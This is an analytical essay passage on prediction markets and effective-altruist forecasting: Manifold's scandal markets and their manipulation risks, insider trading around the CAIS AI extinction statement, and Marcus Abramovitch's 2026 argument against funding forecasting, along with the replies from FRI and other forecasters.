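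A commenter in the FTX thread raised this problem, suggesting that a corrupt billionaire would first bet on their own innocence. The standard reply is that such a bet looks suspicious and subsidises investigators. Suppose the billionaire's bets let others buy 100,000 Yes shares at two cents each, and each share pays $1 if the fraud comes out. An investigator who finds proof can spend $2,000 and make a profit of $98,000. But if the investigation costs $20,000, it is worth starting only if the chance of finding proof is above about 20%. The subsidy therefore helps people who already have a good lead, but it won't pay anyone to investigate a billionaire they have no particular reason to suspect.

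The reply also assumes real money. One participant argued that mana was close to cash for many effective altruists because they could donate it to charity, but *Manifold markets isn't very good* described that option as already gone in 2024. The higher stakes of real money would reward investigators, but also people who control the outcome. A reader of Astral Codex Ten described a fraudster who publicly bets on being honest through 2023, secretly buys cheap shares that pay out if the fraudster commits fraud in 2024, and then commits it and collects on both bets.

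Markets can hurt innocent people even when nobody manipulates them, because traders may believe a false rumour and push the price up. Alexander replied that people believe false rumours anyway, and that a market at least makes it easy to see when they do. He thought only a cartoonish villain would invent an accusation to win play money. He is probably right about the motive, but a public page with a person's name and a probability of fraud can spread a rumour much further than gossip would. Manifold had a bot that illustrated each market with an AI-generated picture, including one of the philosopher William MacAskill in the middle of a scandal.

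It is also difficult to choose criteria for settling these markets. Few sexual assault cases reach court, so the price of a market that requires a conviction could stay low even for a known offender. If the outcome depends on somebody's opinion, traders may expect a high price to sway that person, and the market could help cause its own result. The creator of a Manifold market on whether Scott Alexander (Scott Siskind, psychiatrist and writer) would be charged with any felony preferred criminal charges to convictions, because people often settle before a conviction. Charges are a clearer criterion, but they miss serious wrongdoing that isn't a crime or that prosecutors never pursue.

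Alexander decided to keep encouraging scandal markets as an experiment without taking them too seriously. He said he had made his 33% pledge partly by mistake, partly as a joke, and partly because he knew he had enough mana to push down any price he considered unfair. If the subject of a scandal market can push prices down, these markets are a poor check on that person and their friends.

### Pressure on the person who opens the market

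Young kept making markets about important people, including whether they would commit crimes and whether their claims were accurate. He wrote that on at least three occasions someone told him a market was extremely harmful to a particular person. He said that powerful people and their friends can put a lot of pressure on someone with one angry message, and found it strange that the people who contacted him often professed to support "good epistemic practices". He got little thanks for the markets and lost goodwill he valued.

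Young admitted that he took some pleasure in feeling like a martyr, sometimes pushed back too hard against criticism, and was unsure whether he should have made some of the markets. He didn't identify the cases, so readers can't tell which complaints were bullying and which came from people with a real grievance. But if well-connected people can get markets about themselves removed by complaining, the remaining markets would be a biased sample, mostly about less influential people.

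### The leaked extinction statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement's signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ten days before CAIS published it, a user called Quinesweeper opened three Manifold markets on whether another well-recognised statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Manifold described these events in *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS* (2023).

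Traders without inside knowledge quickly pushed the May market down to 10%. Then people who had seen or heard about the statement began buying Yes. CAIS asked Quinesweeper to delete the market, because the statement could have leaked before CAIS had a press release ready. Quinesweeper sold their shares and asked Manifold to remove the market, without naming CAIS. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, and suggested ways to make this one less visible. Quinesweeper unlisted it and hid some comments, which made other users more curious.

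Some insiders flooded the comments with jokes, and a few agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying cheaply. Jack, one of the site's top traders, was 95% sure that someone had inside information but couldn't tell when the statement would come out. He put the chance of a May release at 55%, bet against it at the market's higher price, and lost. The writer Katja Grace, who had signed the statement, waited until it was public before buying. She bought 24 minutes before CAIS announced the statement on Twitter, moving the price from 59% to 92%.

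A LessWrong commenter argued that insider trading is harmless in this kind of market because it makes the price more accurate. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, thought that having time to present the statement properly mattered more than an accurate forecast of whether it was coming. Hendrycks had the better argument, because nobody seems to have made a better decision by learning of the statement a few days early, while CAIS could have lost much of the attention it hoped for. The statement still made headlines around the world.

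The market also gave the insiders a reason to hide what they knew. They capped their bids and spread jokes, which made the price less informative while they profited from it. Even the case for accuracy is therefore weaker than the commenter assumed.

Manifold apologised to CAIS for any stress, but expected to keep refusing requests to delete markets for the sake of secrecy. It also suggested questions that would have been more useful, such as whether a statement signed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, would lead to discussion in the US government. The answer could have helped CAIS decide whose signature to seek. But Altman might be more willing to sign a statement that politicians were already likely to notice, so a high price wouldn't necessarily mean that his signature would cause the discussion.

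## Should donors keep paying for forecasting?

By 2026, EA donors had paid for many of the platforms, tools and tournaments that proposals like Young's relied on. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch argued that they should stop. He had been the top-ranked trader on Manifold for about a year and was still eighth more than two years after he quit. He had also made a mid-five-figure sum on the real-money market Polymarket. He pointed out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He now works at the AI company Mechanize and spends much of his free time on animal welfare.

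### Abramovitch's case

Abramovitch thinks supporters of forecasting should choose a problem and then look for tools that would help solve it, instead of starting with forecasting and asking how it could improve decisions. He compared them to cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who also believe in a tool and keep looking for uses for it.

Young estimates that EA has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects forecasts from experts and skilled forecasters, and millions a year for Metaculus. Commercial markets are much bigger. Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions, and he estimates total trading at about $500 billion a year. He therefore doesn't accept that forecasting is too new to judge. The trading gives people odds on basketball players' statistics and on whether bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes.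 If forecasts were valuable, he would expect funders to pay forecasting teams directly or subsidise markets on important questions, but they have mostly paid for more platforms and tools.

Other EA spending has visible results. Abramovitch cited hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. He knew of very few cases where a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about anything that matters in itself.

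Some donors defend forecasting as hits-based giving, or funding many long shots in the hope that a few huge successes make up for the rest. Abramovitch replies that this strategy requires donors to stop when the successes don't come. He suspects they continue because forecasting has become part of EA culture, as a game that lets people be right when others are wrong and feel they have improved the world's knowledge by moving a market from 57% to 53%. He estimates that the community has spent thousands of person-years on forecasting.

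The argument about hits is weaker than it sounds if hits are rare. If each grant has a 2% chance of a huge success, a donor who makes 20 grants has a 67% chance of seeing none, even if the strategy is excellent. But that calculation assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently. Most forecasting grants depend on decision makers using the forecasts, and the companies that tried internal markets mostly didn't use them. If decision makers won't use forecasts, the grants will tend to fail together, and making more of them won't help.

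Abramovitch also applies his standard unevenly. He lists AI bills that "almost passed" as tangible results, but these are about as hard to credit to a particular grant as a better-informed decision is.

### A reply that is probably Young's

One long reply came from a Swift Centre forecaster who had worked for a prediction market and now worked on community notes, the user-written fact-checks on the social network X. The author is probably Young, though the evidence is circumstantial. He has forecast for the Swift Centre, and his *World's First AI Community Note* describes building a program that writes such notes.

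The forecaster agreed that donors had spent the $100 million badly, but blamed their choice of projects. Donors had funded large institutions and platforms instead of "smaller, weirder, mechanism-design bets". Mechanism design means devising rules for group decisions, such as new voting systems. Metaculus had received a lot of money in five years and "not clearly changed much". The forecaster wasn't sure that FRI had been worth the cost, and thought Coefficient Giving often ignored the people with the most interesting ideas.

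The reply gave an example of what better mechanisms might fix, describing a conversation with someone at an enormous technology company where decision-making sounded almost unbelievably dysfunctional. Hardly anyone funds work on better ways of organising decisions, though the joint-stock company and democracy show how valuable they can be.

Abramovitch called it "a bit of a cop out" to say that forecasting can't be judged on its merits because the money was spent poorly. He has a point, because small projects have been tried too, and Young's own site, Doubtful, failed. But Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million grant to Metaculus in 2022 would have paid for about 30 projects the size of Doubtful, so a donor could accept many failures if one project turned out to be very good. If Young is the author, he also has an interest in this argument, because he builds such projects.

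Young may also have changed his mind less than the reply suggests. In 2023 he was already telling funders that forecasting wasn't very useful to decision makers. In his later comments, he still called forecasts "useful on balance" and said people should then investigate them. He has also long been interested in voting systems and in software that maps people's opinions.

Young's views changed more on prediction markets. He had once proposed letting market prices direct grants, but he was now less sure that the markets did more good than harm, because bankruptcies and intimate partner violence might outweigh any benefit from better coordination. Still, he insisted in his reply that something can be bad on balance without being useless, and said he would have been more interested in a post arguing that EA forecasting had caused massive harm. Abramovitch answered that he had only meant to call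 forecasting overrated.

### Is *AI 2027* a success for forecasting?

The forecaster asked why *AI 2027* didn't count as a valuable result. Experienced forecasters had helped write it, it had changed the debate about AI, and the US vice president had apparently read it.

Abramovitch thought the scenario's aggressive predictions would make people who worry about AI look like the boy who cried wolf. It has robots filling large parts of the ocean by early 2030, and he offered to bet that they would occupy less than 20% of it by the end of 2032. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, also thought they would probably fall short, but gave them about a 33% chance of reaching 20% by then.

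The scenario's dates look less embarrassing than Abramovitch expected. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, announced that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, looked likely in 2027 after all. This new forecast comes from the same people, so it doesn't confirm the old one, but the old one can soon be tested against events.

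Even if the scenario in *AI 2027* proves accurate, it would be weak evidence for funding forecasting platforms. Lifland said that such work is valuable mainly for its deep thinking and new frameworks, and that he was much more excited about it than about pooling many people's quick estimates. The scenario's influence also doesn't show that its readers made better decisions. *AI 2027* does support a narrower case for paying people with good forecasting records to write detailed scenarios.

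Some commenters also argued that forecasting helps employers find talent. Joel Becker, another former top Manifold trader, went on to run well-known studies at METR, which evaluates AI systems. exmateriae, a professional forecaster for Metaculus and the Swift Centre, pointed to a Metaculus forecasting contest sponsored by the investment firm Bridgewater, which reportedly contacts the top entrants. Abramovitch suspected that capable people simply do well at both forecasting and their later jobs. A contest could still be useful if it reveals ability that employers would otherwise miss. But this is an argument for cheap contests, and it holds even if nobody uses the forecasts.

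### Did forecasts change anyone's decisions?

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, gave the fullest answer to Abramovitch's demand for results. He said FRI had advised senior US national security officials and informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company needs as its models become more capable. Most of the details were confidential.

His best public example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which FRI asked experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. They predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. The tournament also showed that people's disagreements about AI's effects weren't about progress on those benchmarks. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks. Rosenberg said FRI had been told that the tournament contributed to this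 decision, and the public announcement cites the tournament.

This is an example of a forecast affecting a decision, and the reasoning makes sense. If everyone expects the existing tests to become too easy, and the results wouldn't settle the argument anyway, a funder should pay for different tests. But Rosenberg claimed only that the tournament "partially inspired" the call, and Coefficient Giving might have made it without FRI. Coefficient Giving was also one of FRI's funders and already sympathetic to forecasting, so the example is weak evidence of whether a sceptical government department would act on a forecast.

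Critics objected that outsiders can't check the confidential claims. One added that showing that a forecast influenced a policy isn't enough, because the influence might be bad. Another thought that superforecasters in the tournament had put the risk of human extinction from AI far too low, so FRI's advice might have made companies' policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the work with companies had mostly covered biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree.

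Confidentiality is a reasonable excuse for not publishing the details, but some checks are still possible. FRI has shown case studies to its funders and asked them to assess the impact. It would be more convincing if an outside evaluator interviewed the officials about what they would have done without the forecast. Eva, a commenter involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers forecast the results of studies, offered to describe some cases privately to an outside observer. She was also planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would be much better evidence than testimonials.

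The Swift Centre's representative listed work with AI companies, advice to a British minister's team on a central policy, and an upcoming secondment to an influential committee. These examples show that some institutions want forecasting help, but not that the help improves their decisions. One commenter wasn't sure that helping AI companies was good, since it might speed up dangerous development.

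One commenter thought research into the difficulty of growing meat from cells had probably improved how millions of dollars were allocated in animal welfare. If cheap cultured meat is further away than enthusiasts believe, donors can put more into campaigns against cages, which already work. Another commenter doubted that the research had moved people in the right direction. Even when a forecast changes a budget, donors may not know whether the change was an improvement until they learn whether the forecast was right.

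Rosenberg acknowledged that he had been "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress, which they often underestimated, and that the impact of forecasting research was far from what he had dreamed of. He argued that the fair comparison for FRI was with think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also hard to trace. That is a better comparison than malaria nets, but it doesn't show that FRI is as useful as those organisations.

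### Do crowds beat three clever people?

Abramovitch doubted that donors needed crowds and thought that asking three smart people would produce more useful information. Eva replied that in a working paper using data from the Social Science Prediction Platform, averaging people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%. Mean squared error works like the Brier score, but for quantities as well as yes-or-no events. Better weighting and other small adjustments removed about 60% of the remaining error. Together, the two steps would leave about 16% of the original error (0.4 × 0.4).

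These figures sound like a decisive win for crowds, but most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few people. Suppose each forecast contains some error that everyone shares and some that is individual and independent. Averaging reduces only the individual part:

Error of the average = shared error + individual error ÷ number of people

If a very large crowd removes 60% of a typical forecaster's error, the shared part of the error is 0.4 and the individual part is 0.6. Three typical forecasters would then have an error of 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.6, a 40% cut, and ten would have 0.46. Three cleverer people would match the whole crowd if their average had a third less error than that of three typical forecasters.

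Eva made a similar point, saying that even five forecasts provide most of the benefit of a larger number. But she also said that people know how many forecasters to ask, and how to correct their biases, because someone funded research on forecasting. Asking three experts is also a kind of forecasting. Abramovitch's objection is therefore stronger against large platforms than against this research.

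The result may not transfer to other questions. Another commenter noted that people on the social science platform often know the methods and the subject well, and doubted that detailed technical questions on Metaculus would attract the same expertise. A third commenter had posted questions on Metaculus, but the results usually didn't change their views because so few people had forecast. Paying five suitable experts would probably have helped that person more than another year of funding for the site.

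Forecasts can also help researchers decide how many participants to recruit for an experiment. Researchers have to guess the size of the effect to work this out, and halving the expected effect roughly quadruples the number of participants they need. Eva said she would never run an experiment without using forecasts for this purpose. A forecast that prevents a study from being far too small is clearly valuable, and this use of forecasting starts with a problem, as Abramovitch thinks it should.

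### Gambling and other harms

Real-money markets can hurt their users. Fortune (2026) described a man named Burmeister whose first bet on Kalshi was on a film's review score. He moved on to sports, mostly baseball, and lost more than $2,000 in six months. "Kalshi was my entrance into gambling," he said. Mental health clinicians warned that prediction markets could worsen problem gambling, and a growing number of young people, especially men, were losing money on them. People traded more than $1.2 billion on the Super Bowl alone.

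One commenter on Abramovitch's post called Kalshi a back door to sports gambling in every US state. Another pointed out that trading for profit is at best zero-sum, since successful forecasters win money from other users, some of whom may have trouble stopping. The same commenter doubted that a little extra accuracy justified this harm.

A rough estimate in the thread put gambling-related suicides at 72,000 a year, assuming they make up 10% of the world's 720,000 annual suicides. The 10% was based on figures of 4.2% for the Australian state of Victoria and 19.4% for Hong Kong, which would give a range of about 30,000 to 140,000 deaths worldwide. Neither place is representative of the world, and the total covers every kind of gambling, so it can't be used to estimate the harm from prediction markets. The claim about partner violence also comes from research on legal sports betting, and readers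 disagreed about how strong it was.

These harms are a good reason not to subsidise real-money exchanges or campaign for looser rules on them. They are a weaker argument against the grants that Abramovitch attacked, because Metaculus doesn't take bets, Manifold uses play money, and FRI runs surveys and tournaments. EA enthusiasm may have helped make commercial markets respectable, but nobody in the dispute measured how much. Rosenberg, who wants more funding for forecasting research, agreed that much of the impact of prediction markets seemed negative.

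### How much donors spent, and who should pay now

The participants disagreed about how much money was involved. *Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded*, a LessWrong post signed "Ben", put Coefficient Giving's spending at about $50 million over nearly a decade. Ben called this $10 million a year, but it is closer to $5 million. A commenter under Abramovitch's post said that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025. If both figures are right, nearly a third of the spending came in 2025.

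Another commenter thought AI-focused donors spent perhaps $10 million a year, even counting projects such as *AI 2027* and METR. Abramovitch's estimate was closer to $25 million, because other funds also make forecasting grants. Ben's total and Abramovitch's $100 million don't necessarily conflict, because Ben's covers one funder, while Abramovitch's also includes other EA donors and investments in companies such as Manifold.

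Abramovitch had to correct at least one item. The Swift Centre's representative denied that it had received millions, and said that most of its earnings came from projects for organisations that wanted forecasts. The denial is hard to reconcile with the $2 million from the FTX Future Fund listed on the centre's EA Forum page, unless FTX's bankruptcy meant that the centre never received all the money or had to return some.

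The Swift Centre's representative also thought forecasting had probably received too much money, mostly for platforms and research. They would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to keep sites like Metaculus running as a public good, and more to help institutions use forecasts. Ben agreed that tens of millions more would probably bring a poor return, but defended the early grants. He argued that paying for a platform is like paying for Wikipedia instead of hiring teams of encyclopedia writers, because tens of thousands of people can then use it for free.

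The comparison with Wikipedia supports funding the launch of a platform, but a donor deciding whether to renew a grant needs to know what another million dollars would add. Commercial markets won't cover every question, since few gamblers want to bet on how cultured meat will affect the number of caged hens. Donors could pay for forecasts on questions like this one at a time, and would soon learn which ones people want answered.

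Founders Pledge advises donors and has made many forecasting grants. One of its employees, who is also a superforecaster, divided spending on forecasting into four kinds: improving accuracy, spreading forecasting through new platforms, building it into influential institutions, and supporting groups whose forecasts other organisations use. The employee saw little value in further precision, because no important institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. If the true chance is 65%, forecasting 63% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004.

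The employee saw more promise in building forecasting into institutions, and had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed thought the main benefit was that staff had to write useful questions, find out where they disagreed, and break their reasoning into steps. They saw accurate forecasts as a side effect. This is plausible, and close to Young's case for stating probabilities. But if the process matters more than the forecasts, a funder should compare it with cheaper ways to get people to explain their reasoning, such as the Delphi method.

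Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, had already announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund before Abramovitch published. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools stopped accepting applications on 7 February 2026. On 25 February, it added a notice about the closure and said it expected to support fewer of the submitted proposals than it had planned. It didn't give a reason, so the closure isn't evidence that it shared Abramovitch's view. On the fund's page, which it is keeping online until the end of 2026, it still argues that explicit forecasts make assumptions clearer and accuracy measurable, and describes using them internally.

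Forecasting projects can still apply for funding elsewhere. EA Funds has announced a Transformative AI Fund that will support forecasting alongside its main work on AI safety and governance. Abramovitch himself expected Coefficient Giving to keep making at least $5 million of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027. One commenter welcomed the closure of the separate forecasting fund because proposals would now have to compete with other projects. Rosenberg broadly accepted this competition for FRI, since most of its money had gone to work on AI or on automating forecasts.

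Automation could soon change what donors need to buy. Rosenberg expected AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, and to let officials ask about confidential documents they could never show to a crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's tests, put professional forecasters ahead of the bots, although Wilson found no statistically significant lead in the summer 2026 contest. Abramovitch responded that donors could relax and let the AIs do the forecasting. If Rosenberg is right about the cost, paying people to produce more forecasts will make little sense. Donors would still need to find decision makers who have a choice to make and would act on a forecast.
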